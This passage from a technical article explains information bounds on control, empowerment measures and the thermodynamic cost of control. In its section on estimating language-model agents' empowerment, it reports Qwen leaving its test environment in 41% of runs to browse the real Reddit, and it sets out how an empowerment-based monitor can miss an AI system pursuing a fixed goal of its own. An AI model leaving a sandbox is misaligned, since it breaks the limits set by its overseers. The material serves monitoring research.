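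Most of that gap probably arises instead because the Lyapunov exponent averages over the whole trajectory, including visits to the middle of the range, where the map shrinks the distance between nearby states. A controlled trajectory stays near the fixed point, away from the middle, and every step there stretches that distance by a factor of r − 2. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the minimum rate for holding a nonlinear system at an equilibrium comes from applying the data rate theorem to its linear approximation there. For the logistic map this gives log₂(r − 2) bits per step, which is higher than the Lyapunov exponent in all four simulated cases.

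| Setting r | Fixed point | Lyapunov exponent (bits per step) | Local requirement (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5950 | 0.722 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 3.6825 | 0.728 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3.7825 | 0.736 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 3.9290 | 0.746 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

At r = 3.7825, the variance of x must be at least 1.27 times the variance of the sensor's noise according to the Lyapunov exponent, or 2.18 times according to the local stretching factor. The correction strength given for one of Touchette and Lloyd's simulations should produce a ratio of about 2.25, so their controller was probably close to the best possible. The Lyapunov exponent is the right figure for an agent that has to follow a typical chaotic trajectory across the whole range, but it understates the information rate needed to stay at one unstable point.

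### The passive entropy rate

The data rate theorem determines whether an agent can hold a state at all, but not how tightly. It also requires no information when a system is stable, even if noise keeps pushing the state away from where the agent wants it. In *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026), Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues proved a bound that covers both cases.

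Suppose an agent keeps a system in a steady distribution, such as a narrow peak around a target. If the agent stops, the system's own passive dynamics take over and the distribution begins to spread. The passive entropy rate is how fast the entropy rises at the moment control stops, and the bound is

information rate ≥ passive entropy rate

The information rate is again the new information that each action carries about the states so far, beyond what earlier actions revealed, but now per second. The agent has to remove entropy as fast as the passive dynamics produce it, and it can do this only with information. The proof turns this into an exact statement:

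1. Split a very short interval into two parts. First the agent's action moves the state from x to y, and then the passive dynamics move it from y to x′.
2. The distribution is steady, so x′ has the same entropy as x. The action must therefore remove exactly as much entropy as the passive dynamics add.
3. To someone who knows every action, the latest one only shifts the state by a known amount, which leaves that person's uncertainty unchanged. The entropy removed therefore equals the new information in the latest action, plus what the earlier actions revealed about x, minus what the full record of actions reveals about y.
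4. By the data processing inequality, the passive dynamics cannot increase what the record reveals about the state, so it reveals at least as much about y as about x′. In a steady state, it reveals as much about x′ as the earlier record did about x. The last two terms in step 3 therefore add up to zero or less.
5. The entropy that the passive dynamics add is then no greater than the new information in the latest action. Dividing by the length of the interval gives the bound.

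The Touchette-Lloyd theorem had to allow for the best blind policy from any initial distribution. This bound uses only the distribution that the agent maintains, so it is much easier to calculate. That distribution is enough because every action here is a shift, and applying the same shift to two different states can never bring them together.

Under this definition of information, if an agent attaches a spring to the system, the spring's pulls carry information about the state even though nothing has measured it, because the spring pulls harder when the state is further away. Leighton and colleagues show that the bound also applies to the information flowing into a controller's internal state, as long as the controller's actions depend on the system only through that internal state. Anyone who wants to show that an agent is sensing should therefore count springs and similar devices among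 the passive dynamics.

### Holding a noisy bit

Suppose a bit flips at random once per second on average, and an agent wants it to be 0. If the agent keeps it at 0 a fraction p of the time, the passive entropy rate is

(2p − 1) log₂ (p/(1 − p))

bits per second. For p = 0.7, random flips take the bit from 0 to 1 at an average of 0.7 times per second and back at 0.3 times per second. The net flow of probability is 0.4 per second, and each unit of flow raises the entropy by log₂(0.7/0.3) = 1.22 bits, so the agent needs at least 0.49 bits per second.

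The required information rate rises quickly with accuracy. The agent needs 2.5 bits per second to keep the bit correct 90% of the time, 6.5 for 99% and 9.9 for 99.9%. Perfect control would require an infinite rate. One flip per second can require more than one bit per second because the agent has to learn both that a flip happened and when, and a more accurate agent has to know the time more precisely.

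### Why the most efficient controller makes mistakes

A controller that flips the bit only when it is wrong uses more information than necessary. The controller that needs the least information also flips the bit sometimes when it is right. The table compares two controllers that both keep the bit correct 70% of the time. The information rate for the first controller comes from solving the equations that Leighton and colleagues give for controllers of this kind.

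| | Flips only wrong bits | Most efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Flips per second while the bit is wrong | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Flips per second while the bit is right | 0 | 0.43 |
| Average flips per second | 0.4 | 1 |
| Information needed (bits per second) | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The first controller wastes information. Just after it flips the bit, anyone who saw the flip knows that the bit is correct. Random flips gradually make this knowledge out of date, so noise destroys information that the controller had to acquire. The second controller makes 0.7 corrections and 0.3 mistakes per second, so after one of its flips the bit is correct with probability 0.7, the same as before. Its past actions therefore give no information about the present state that noise could destroy.

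The controller also plays the random flips backwards. Noise turns 0 into 1 at a rate of 0.7 per second and 1 into 0 at 0.3 per second, and the controller does the reverse. Leighton and colleagues found that this method works more generally. The controller looks at the current state, uses Bayes' rule to work out which states the passive dynamics might have brought it from, picks one at random according to its probability, and moves the system there. If the passive dynamics are the same everywhere, and the controller can see the whole state and move it by any amount, this method reaches the bound exactly.

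The mistakes are worthwhile only when information is the scarce resource. The efficient controller flips the bit two and a half times as often, so if flips wear out the equipment, the other controller may be better. An agent with plenty of information would do better still by correcting every error immediately.

### A particle on a hill

For a particle that moves along a line, diffuses with constant D and drifts away from the target at a rate k times its distance, holding a normal distribution with variance s takes at least

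k + D/s

nats per unit of time, or 1.44 times as many bits. The first term comes from instability and matches the data rate theorem. The second comes from noise, and it grows without limit as the target gets narrower.

Leighton and colleagues tested the bound on a particle moving in two dimensions over a landscape shaped like a sombrero, with a hill in the middle and a circular valley around it. The top of the hill is unstable, and the data rate theorem requires 2.9 bits per unit of time to hold the particle there. A point in the valley is stable, so the theorem requires no information. For an average squared distance of 0.1 from the target, on a scale where the valley has a radius of 1, their formula gives 60 bits per unit of time for the hilltop and 54 for the valley. When control is this tight, nearly all the information is used to counteract noise, and the target's stability makes little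 difference.

The time-reversal controller came close to the bound in both cases, although the landscape's slope varies. The slope is nearly constant within a small enough region, so the conditions for reaching the bound almost hold. The paper also applies the bound to information engines, which use measurements to extract heat.

### How bacteria swim towards food

Many bacteria swim towards higher concentrations of food, but random knocks keep changing their direction. The paper models a cell that swims in two dimensions at constant speed and controls only its heading. The score is the cell's average speed towards the food as a fraction of its swimming speed.

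At low information rates, even a little information raises the best possible score noticeably. The score grows with the square root of the rate, so a cell needs four times as much information to double its score. The required rate rises steeply as the score nears its maximum. A score of 0.99 takes about 2,500 times as much information as a score of 0.1.

To reach the bound, a cell would have to steer smoothly and know whether to turn left or right. Real bacteria usually sense only whether the concentration is rising or falling. *E. coli* runs and tumbles, swimming straight for a while and then picking a new direction at random. This does much worse than the bound allows. Other species, including *Vibrio cholerae*, reverse direction instead. Leighton and colleagues prove that when information is very scarce, reversing is the best strategy for a cell that cannot tell left from right, and that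 remembering earlier readings would not help. The best cell reverses more often when heading the wrong way, but it also reverses fairly often when heading the right way, much like the controller that sometimes flips a correct bit.

An earlier estimate puts the information rate of real bacteria at around 0.01 bits per second, so they may well be in the range where this result applies. According to the paper, the reversing species plausibly evolved to use the optimal strategy. The proof shows that reversing is efficient in a simplified model, but not that these species reverse because it is efficient. If efficiency were the only evolutionary pressure, we would also have to explain why *E. coli* tumbles.

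### When the bound is loose or says nothing

The run-and-tumble cell shows that an agent can fall short of the bound because its sensors or actions are limited. An agent also falls short if its actions depend on past states in ways that its current state and earlier actions do not explain, or if its past actions carry information about the present state that noise then erases. In principle we can measure these last two kinds of waste, and together they account for the whole gap.

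If the passive dynamics vary from place to place, the bound may be unreachable, and there is usually no simple way to find the best controller. A particle in a bowl-shaped trap is an exception. Without control, its position settles into a normal distribution with a variance of 1. To hold the variance at s, an agent needs at least 1/s − 1 nats per unit of time. For s = 0.2, this is 4 nats, or 5.77 bits. The time-reversal controller uses 5.81 bits, and a controller with a slightly weaker pull and slightly less noise reaches the bound exactly.

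The formula becomes negative if s is greater than 1. The agent then wants a broader distribution than the trap produces, so the entropy falls when control stops. The information rate cannot be negative, so the bound adds no constraint. In this example the agent needs no information, because it can reach a variance of 5 by shaking the particle at random without looking at it. Time reversal is no longer the best method, since it would use 0.12 bits per unit of time to achieve the same result.

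## Measuring how many futures an agent could choose between

An agent that holds a system in one state may have been able to hold it in many others. Empowerment measures how much choice the agent had, as the channel capacity from its actions to later states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They began with cases where options seem valuable whatever the goal. Money lets a person do more things, high status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and good Othello players try to keep many moves open.

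They calculated the capacity from a sequence of n actions to what the agent senses after the last of them:

E = max over p(a) of I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₙ)

Here S is the reading of the agent's sensor and p(a) is the probability of each sequence of actions. The agent has to be able to sense the difference its actions make, so an agent with a hundred actions whose results all seem the same to it has an empowerment of zero. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, even indirectly, the neuron adds nothing to your empowerment.

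Empowerment can also be defined through KL divergence. Suppose an onlooker must commit to one forecast before the agent acts, and the agent then does whatever departs furthest from that forecast, as measured by KL divergence. If the onlooker chooses the forecast that keeps the worst departure as small as possible, the size of that departure is the agent's empowerment. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a version in which the agent can react as it goes.

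### Counting cells on a grid

Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an endless square grid. At each step it can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and it senses its own position. Each sequence of moves leads to exactly one cell, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five. Five-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits.

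There are 3,125 five-step sequences, but many of them end in the same cell. An agent that picks each step at random tends to end near where it started, and its moves carry only 5.07 bits about its final position. To get the full 5.93 bits, it has to choose sequences so that all 61 cells are equally likely.

Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose that one time in ten, after the last step, a gust of wind carries the agent to one of the other 60 cells at random. Someone who knows the agent's moves is now uncertain about the final cell by 1.06 bits, so empowerment falls to 5.93 − 1.06 = 4.87 bits. An agent with 29 perfectly reliable choices would have the same empowerment, and 29 is less than half of the 61 choices this agent would have without the wind.

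### Finding the best mixture of actions

The wind affects every cell in the same way, so the agent still does best by aiming at each cell equally often. With most kinds of noise, the best mix of actions is less obvious. Suppose one action always leaves a lamp on, and another turns it off half the time and otherwise leaves it on. How often should the agent use the unreliable action to have the most influence over the lamp?

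The usual method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. For each action, calculate the KL divergence of its outcomes from the outcomes of the current mixture.
3. Multiply the action's probability by 2 to the power of that divergence, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the average divergence settles. That average is the empowerment.

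With equal probabilities, the two lamp actions carry 0.311 bits. The first update lowers the probability of the unreliable action to 46%, which raises the information to 0.317 bits. The probability settles at 40%, with 0.322 bits, the equivalent of 1.25 reliable options. At every stage, the true maximum lies between the average divergence and the largest one, so the gap between them bounds the remaining error. The problem is concave, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a mixture that is only locally best.

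When the dynamics are deterministic, a single update is enough. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state. If the agent uses all the actions equally often, they carry only 0.08 bits. One update raises the probability of the other action to one half and the information to 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes.

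The main difficulty is the number of sequences, which reaches 9.8 million for ten steps on the grid. A review by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), also called *Empowerment*, describes a shortcut that keeps only the few sequences that add most to empowerment, extends those, and repeats.

### Continuous states

An agent that controls a position on a line without any noise could in principle encode unlimited information in the decimal places. Its empowerment is then infinite in every state, so the measure can't be used to compare states. *C-STEP* (2026) proposes a separate definition for such agents, in which the score is highest when the agent's actions spread it evenly over everything it can reach.

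Jung and colleagues instead add a little random noise, which they regard as a realistic limit on the precision of sensors or actions. They then run the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm with random samples of each action's outcomes in place of the sum over states. If the agent doesn't know the dynamics in advance, it learns them from the transitions it observes.

A faster approximation, which *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes, treats actions as small nudges whose effects add up, and assumes that both nudges and noise are normally distributed. For a single direction of movement, empowerment is then

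½ log₂ (1 + P/N)

where P is the variance the agent can produce and N is the variance of the noise. With several directions, the agent divides a fixed budget of variance among them. If the noise has variance 1 in one direction and 4 in the other, an agent with a budget of 3 does best to spend it all on the quieter direction. With a budget of 5, it should spend 4 on the quiet direction and 1 on the noisy one.

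The assumed noise has a large effect on empowerment. If P/N is 15, empowerment is 2 bits. If the assumed noise has a tenth of that standard deviation, empowerment is 5.3 bits, although the agent can do nothing new. Figures for continuous systems are comparable only when they are calculated with the same noise.

### Horizon, sensors and actions

Klyubin and colleagues also measured empowerment in a maze of 100 cells. With a horizon of one step, empowerment depends only on how many walls surround the agent. With five steps, it ranges from 3.46 bits in the most enclosed cell, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best-connected one, where it can reach 46. The maps for longer horizons look much like a map of each cell's average distance to the rest of the maze, although the agent looks only a few steps ahead. This similarity need not hold in other environments, because something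 just beyond the horizon, such as a door to a larger maze, would change the agent's prospects without changing its empowerment.

A horizon can also be too long. Salge and colleagues point out that in 100 steps an agent could reach any of the maze's 100 cells from any other, so every cell would score log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another.

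We also can't find the empowerment of a long sequence by adding up the empowerment of its single steps. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the example of an environment where the agent takes two actions, each 0 or 1, and only then sees whether they differ. If the agent picks both at random, knowing one action doesn't help predict the result, but the two together determine it, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

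Empowerment depends on the agent's sensors as well as its horizon. In another of the 2005 experiments, Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the open grid. A fixed box blocks some routes, and five-step empowerment next to it drops as low as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because every combination of agent position and box position is a separate outcome. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere.

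In the companion paper, they used simulated evolution to design sensors and actions for agents around a signal source. Agents near the source needed only four actions to reach 4 bits, the maximum for a sensor with 16 possible readings. Further away, their steps were too short to change the reading much, and the best score was 2.8 bits. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, agents at all six test locations reached 4 bits.

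So a high score may reflect how much the chosen sensor records. If the state includes every key an agent presses, the agent has enormous empowerment over its own keystrokes. Belikov notes that an agent trained to maximize empowerment may get stuck flipping a switch with many settings, because the switch offers many predictable outcomes. For an AI system, the sensed state should contain things we care about, such as files, accounts and money. Empowerment also ignores how much energy each choice would use.

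### What an agent could do and what it does

Ji and colleagues compare two hikers to illustrate the difference between having many options and using them. One climbs to a mountain peak, where many trails begin, and stays there. The other sets out from the peak and takes a different trail each day.

The original measure describes the options available to an agent, and many recent papers call it potential empowerment. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the agent's choices and later states under the policy it follows, so it can never exceed potential empowerment. According to *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), potential empowerment rates a state, while effective empowerment rates a set of policies. Even controllers that aim for high empowerment do not usually exercise it. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) explains that they use one distribution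 of actions to measure their options and another to choose what to do.

Potential empowerment also has to be causal. Salge and colleagues define it by what happens when someone sets the action from outside, since an action and a later state can be correlated merely because they share a cause. In Belikov's example, a dealer stacks cards face up on a table, and a robot waves its left hand for each red card and its right hand for each black one. After ten cards, all ten waves can be worked out from the stack, so they have 10 bits of mutual information with the final state even though the robot had no influence on the cards.

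Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment helps an agent in one setting. Suppose an agent has learned a set of skills, each a complete way of behaving, and then receives a random reward function and picks the skill that earns the most reward under it. If there are finitely many states, and the reward for each is an independent normal draw with mean zero and variance equal to the number of states, then the best skill's reward is on average at least about half the skills' effective empowerment in nats.

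This is only a minimum, and more empowerment does not always mean more reward. In one example from Ji and colleagues, an agent that can reliably reach either of two states has higher empowerment than one that can reach any of three less reliably, yet the second agent earns more on average. The mismatch between empowerment and reward can be much larger in continuous worlds. A knob with a million distinguishable positions, all within a millimetre of one another, offers about 20 bits of choice, but if the reward changes smoothly with position, choosing among them makes almost no difference to the reward. Ji and colleagues also show that an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment over things that hardly affect the rewards.

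### Estimating empowerment from text

Language models act by writing text, and the same web page or game position can appear in countless wordings, so we cannot simply count states. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method called EELMA that works from records of what an agent saw and did. It estimates effective empowerment, which they define as

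average over visited states of I(A; S* | S)

where S is the current state, A is the agent's next action and S* is the state a random number of steps later. The estimate takes four steps:

1. A pretrained language encoder turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, ideally giving similar lists to different descriptions of the same state.
2. A neural network sees an observation, the action that followed, and a batch of later observations from many runs. It learns to give a high score to the one that really came next in that run.
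3. The network learns to do the same from the observation alone, without the action.
4. EELMA subtracts the second score from the first and averages the difference over all the records.

After enough training, each score approximates the logarithm of how much likelier the later observation is than usual. Subtracting one score from the other gives the logarithm of the factor by which knowing the action changes that likelihood, and the average of this difference is the mutual information we want. The subtraction is needed because, as Belikov shows, the first score alone would also reward an agent for being in a state whose future is easy to predict whatever the agent does.

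The two scores also contain errors, which vanish only with perfect training and an unlimited batch. Each training objective gives a lower bound on the mutual information it estimates, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. EELMA gives some negative values, although true mutual information is never negative.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on two text games in which they could calculate effective empowerment directly by counting. In Gridworld, an agent moves among boxes on a small grid, and in the Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks between three rods. The rank correlation across states between EELMA's estimates and the counted values was between 0.80 and 0.94. An agent shut in by immovable boxes scored very low, while one that could push the boxes aside scored much higher.

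They then had a language model reword the observations. Direct counting treats each new wording as a new state, so its typical error in Gridworld was 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for EELMA. For the Tower of Hanoi, they report typical errors of 0.438 bits for direct counting and 0.127 for EELMA. According to the appendix, however, the true average in the Tower of Hanoi was 0.295 bits, and EELMA's estimate fell from 0.223 with the original wording to 0.025 with the new one. That error of 0.27 bits in the average is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.127 for single states, unless the two figures weight the states differently.

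### Does it track performance?

In both games, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward. GPT-4o-mini's effective empowerment in Gridworld fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits without instructions to reason step by step, and its reward fell too. In the Tower of Hanoi, more memory raised both effective empowerment and reward.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. High empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward if rewards are spread uniformly over states and the agent's probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the reward it expects. Nobody has shown that language models choose actions this way, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

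The web results are mixed. Song and colleagues ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all released by spring 2025, on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on copies of websites. On three of the four sites, they report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and reward, though with only four models per site. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depend more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. When they pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. Chance alone would produce a correlation that large about one time in seven. The best of the simpler measures, the variety of pages visited, reached only 0.16.

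The reward in these comparisons also favours speed. On the Reddit copy, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o completed 14%, but o3 earned less reward because it took more steps. EELMA's estimate was 0.39 bits for o3 and 0.71 for GPT-4o, which matches the ranking by reward but reverses the ranking by tasks completed.

Qwen scored surprisingly high on the same site even though it did badly at the task. In 41% of its runs, it left the test environment and went to outside websites, mostly the real Reddit. The high score was misleading as a measure of skill at the task, but it was useful for safety monitoring, which should detect agents that leave their test environment.

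In τ-bench, a customer-service test where agents call software tools, three sizes of Qwen model scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits on airline tasks, in the same order as their rewards. On retail tasks the order reversed. All three models failed at least 93% of the time, and the smaller ones invented a variety of invalid tool calls, each producing a different error message, so the agents were controlling which error they saw.

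### Pivotal actions

EELMA can also score a single action by how much its consequences differ from those of the agent's average action in the same state. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so that agents had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a short memory did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The difference was clear for passwords (0.154 against −0.112) but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a username has no effect until the right password is entered.

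The estimator had no prior information that logging in was important. It could therefore help a monitor find moments when an agent gains access to something, even without a predefined list of such moments. It does not show whether the access is legitimate. In this case, the agent needed to log in to do its job.

Jung and colleagues had found something similar with potential empowerment in a much simpler world, a simulated taxi problem. The score rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was aboard, near the destination. A taxi driver would aim for the same places, though the calculation included no fares or goals.

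### A perfect optimizer can score zero

Effective empowerment has a serious weakness as a sign of strong optimization. Belikov writes the mutual information between an action and a later state as

I(A; S* | S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S*, S)

The last term cannot be negative, so the score cannot exceed H(A|S), the randomness of the action once we know the state. If an agent always does the same thing in the same state, and S includes everything its choice depends on, then H(A|S) is zero. Its effective empowerment is therefore also zero, however powerful it is.

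An agent that wanders at random on the open grid scores 2.32 bits per step, the maximum possible there. An agent that always takes the same route to the same cell scores zero, and if it strays from its favourite action 1% of the time, it still scores at most 0.10 bits. An agent's score may therefore fall as it gets better at pursuing a goal, because it has less reason to vary its actions.

The login experiment depends on this too. GPT-4o typed a valid password 244 times and an invalid one 265 times, so the valid attempts stood out from the invalid ones. In theory, an agent that typed a valid password every time it reached the login page would score zero for doing so, though it would gain just as much access.

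Even so, better agents usually scored higher, probably in part because language models choose their words partly at random. Another reason is that Song and colleagues gave the agents many different goals but did not give those goals to the estimator. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor and is told which end to go to, with each end equally likely. Its first step reveals 1 bit about where it will end up to someone who doesn't know the instructions, and nothing to someone who does. Leaving the goal out avoids a score of zero, but the score then depends on the variety of goals the experimenter chose. It can also count correlation as influence, as with the robot and the cards, because the goal causes both the first step and the destination.

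Another remedy is to measure how much information later states carry about which instruction, or skill, the agent was following. For an agent and environment without randomness, *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) shows that K equally likely skills score γ log K if no two of them ever lead through the same state. Here γ is a number below 1 that sets how far ahead the measure looks. With eight skills and γ = 0.9, the score is 2.7 bits, so a reliable agent can still score above zero. However, the score is the same whether the skills lead to places far apart or very close together.

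The table compares four agents that can see the dial and turn it to any position. The dial starts at a random position, and each agent acts once. The instructions name one of the eight positions at random, and only the last agent pays attention to them. All scores are in bits.

| What the agent does | Potential | Effective, instructions known | Effective, instructions unknown | Instructions to outcome |
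|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the dial alone | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turns it a random amount | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always sets it to 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets it to the position named | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The first and third agents score the same in every column, although one does nothing and the other pursues a single goal perfectly, whatever anyone tells it. No version of empowerment here distinguishes an idle machine from an AI system with a fixed goal of its own, the case that most worries safety researchers.

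Forcing the agent to take an occasional random action would not help much. It would make H(A|S) positive, but an agent with a fixed goal and time to recover would correct for the random action and end up in the same place, so the long-run score would still be close to zero.

A low or falling effective score is therefore not reassuring, because the agent may have lost control of its surroundings or may have settled on what to do with them. A high score also needs checking, since it may come from random behaviour or a variety of error messages. Potential empowerment avoids the problem of deterministic policies and is the better measure of how much power an agent has gained, for example after it obtains a password. But measuring it requires knowing what would happen if the agent took actions it never takes. Records of its behaviour don't contain this information, so we would have to try those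 actions in a copy of the environment.

We can distinguish a machine that does nothing from one that pursues a single goal only by comparing outcomes with a baseline, as KL divergence does, or by disturbing the system to see whether it recovers, as other behavioural tests do.

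## Calculating the least energy that control costs

Every agent is a physical system, so it is subject to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system cannot fall on average. An agent that makes a dial or a room more orderly must therefore add at least as much entropy elsewhere as it removes, usually by releasing heat. Physicists argued for decades about when an agent has to add this entropy, because of an imaginary being that seemed to avoid doing so.

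### Maxwell's demon and the Szilard engine

In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a box of gas divided by a wall with a small hole in it. A demon watches the molecules and opens the hole only to let fast ones through to the left and slow ones through to the right. The left side becomes hotter than the right, and an engine could run on the temperature difference, although the demon does no work on the gas. The demon has a sighted policy, because it decides when to open the hole by observing the molecules.

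In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule. Sagawa and Ueda (2011), in *Information Thermodynamics*, describe the cycle:

1. A box holds one molecule and stays in contact with surroundings at temperature T.
2. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box.
3. The demon observes which half contains the molecule, which gives it one bit of information.
4. The molecule slowly pushes the partition to the far end of the empty half, and the demon collects the work.
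5. The demon removes the partition, and the box is as it was at the start.

One molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant. In step 4 the molecule's volume doubles, and adding up pressure times change in volume gives kT ln 2 of work. At 300 K, a warm room, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The molecule absorbs the same amount of heat from its surroundings. The engine seems to turn heat into work with no other effect, which would violate the second law. A blind demon could not run it, because it would not know which way to let the partition move.

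### The Landauer limit

The cycle does have another effect, because the demon's memory now holds a record of where the molecule was. With a finite memory, the demon must eventually clear old records to make room for new ones. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that this step releases heat. A reset sends both 0 and 1 to 0, so a random bit loses one bit of entropy. The surroundings must gain at least as much, which requires at least

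kT ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

of heat per bit at 300 K. Szilard and, later, Léon Brillouin had thought that the demon paid when it measured. Charles Bennett showed that a measurement need not take any work, so that erasure balances the books.

Like the spring that pulls the dial to 0, a reset needs no information, but it does release heat.

An unreliable reset can release less. If a random bit ends at 0 with probability p, the minimum heat is

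kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln (1 − p)]

For p = 0.9 this is 0.37 kT, because the reset removes only 0.53 bits of entropy.

### How much work a measurement can yield

Sagawa and Ueda extended the second law to any controller that measures a system and acts on the result. Free energy is a system's average energy minus T times its entropy, and at a constant temperature it is the most work the system can supply. If F is the free energy in equilibrium and ΔF is its change over the whole process, then

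work extracted ≤ −ΔF + kT × I

where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the system and the measurement. Without a measurement, this is the ordinary second law. Their proof compares the probability of each path the system can take with that of the same path in reverse. A shorter argument sorts the runs by what the controller saw, much as the proof of the Touchette-Lloyd theorem sorts them by action:

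1. An ideal measurement leaves the system's average energy unchanged. But given the reading, the system's entropy is lower by I on average, so its free energy is higher by kT × I.
2. After any particular reading, the controller carries out a fixed sequence of operations. The ordinary second law applies to these runs, so the work cannot exceed the fall in free energy.
3. At the end, the free energy is at least its equilibrium value. Averaging over all readings gives the bound.

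Szilard's engine reaches this limit, since it gains ln 2 nats of information and extracts kT ln 2 of work. A demon with a faulty sensor can reach it too, if it allows for mistakes. Suppose the sensor indicates the wrong half one time in ten, so that each reading carries 0.37 nats. If the demon trusted every reading and pushed the partition all the way to the wall, it would sometimes be compressing the molecule toward zero volume, which takes unlimited work. It should instead stop the partition when the side it believes is occupied fills 90% of the box. It then gains 0.59 kT of work when the reading is right and loses 1.61 kT when it is wrong, for an average gain of 0.37 kT.

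The same principle applies to a particle in a spring-like trap. If the sensor's error varies as much as the particle's position, the best controller moves the trap's centre by half the measured deviation, as with the noisy thermometer. Such a reading lets a controller extract up to 0.35 kT of work.

### What the demon has to pay

The second half of the account covers the demon's memory. Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, proved two bounds:

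work to measure ≥ ΔFₘ − kT (H − I)

work to erase ≥ kT × H − ΔFₘ

Here H is the entropy of the record in nats, and ΔFₘ is the average rise in the memory's free energy when it goes from blank to holding a record. Neither cost has a minimum of its own that applies to every memory. When we add them, H and ΔFₘ cancel:

work to measure + work to erase ≥ kT × I

The demon therefore uses at least as much work as its information allows it to extract, and the ordinary second law holds for the system and demon together.

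The example memory is a box with two compartments and one particle. The particle is in the first compartment when the memory is blank or records 0, and in the second when it records 1. The table gives the minimum work, in units of kT, needed to record and then erase one random bit.

| First compartment's share of the box | Measure | Erase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
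| 90% | 1.10 | −0.41 | 0.69 |

With the 80% compartment, the demon erases the record by sliding the partition to the middle, which yields 0.22 kT of work on average. It then removes the partition and squeezes the particle back into 80% of the box, which takes 0.22 kT. Erasure therefore takes no net work on average, but the demon has already done work to force the particle into the small compartment whenever it recorded a 1. Landauer's figure is a minimum for erasure only if the memory's states have equal free energy, as in the first row. A calculation of the energy needed for control should therefore include a full cycle of measuring and erasing.

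### Laboratory tests

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues built the first Szilard-type demon (*Information heat engine*, 2010). They pinned a pair of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres wide, to a glass surface at one point, so that collisions with water molecules made the pair rotate at random. An electric field created an energy landscape like a spiral staircase, with barriers about 3 kT high and an overall slope of about 1.1 kT per turn. Without feedback, the beads tended to drift down the staircase.

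A camera recorded the beads' angle every 44 milliseconds. If the beads were near a hilltop, a computer swapped the hills and valleys 1.1 milliseconds later, which left the beads one step further up the staircase. The camera found them near a hilltop 5.9% of the time, so each reading carried 0.22 nats of information. The beads gained 0.062 kT more free energy per cycle than the work done on them, or 28% of the theoretical limit. The rest was lost because the swap was sudden and because the computer did nothing when the beads were elsewhere. When the computer waited much longer before swapping, its information was out of date and the beads moved down the staircase.

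The gain was about 2.6 × 10⁻²² joules per cycle. If the computer drew 100 watts, it used 4.4 joules per cycle, more than 10²² times as much. Toyabe and colleagues suggest that the method could still be useful for powering tiny machines that we cannot drive directly.

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the first direct test of Landauer's limit, reported in 2012. A laser held a glass bead, two micrometres wide, in one of two neighbouring wells that stood for 0 and 1. The team lowered the barrier between the wells from over 8 kT to about 2.2 kT, pushed the bead towards well 0 by moving the water around it, and raised the barrier again. Half the runs began in each well, and all followed the same procedure. From the bead's path, the team calculated how much heat the push released. The average heat approached the Landauer limit as the team slowed the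 erasure. The bead ended in well 0 at most about 95% of the time, because it could hop back before the barrier had fully risen.

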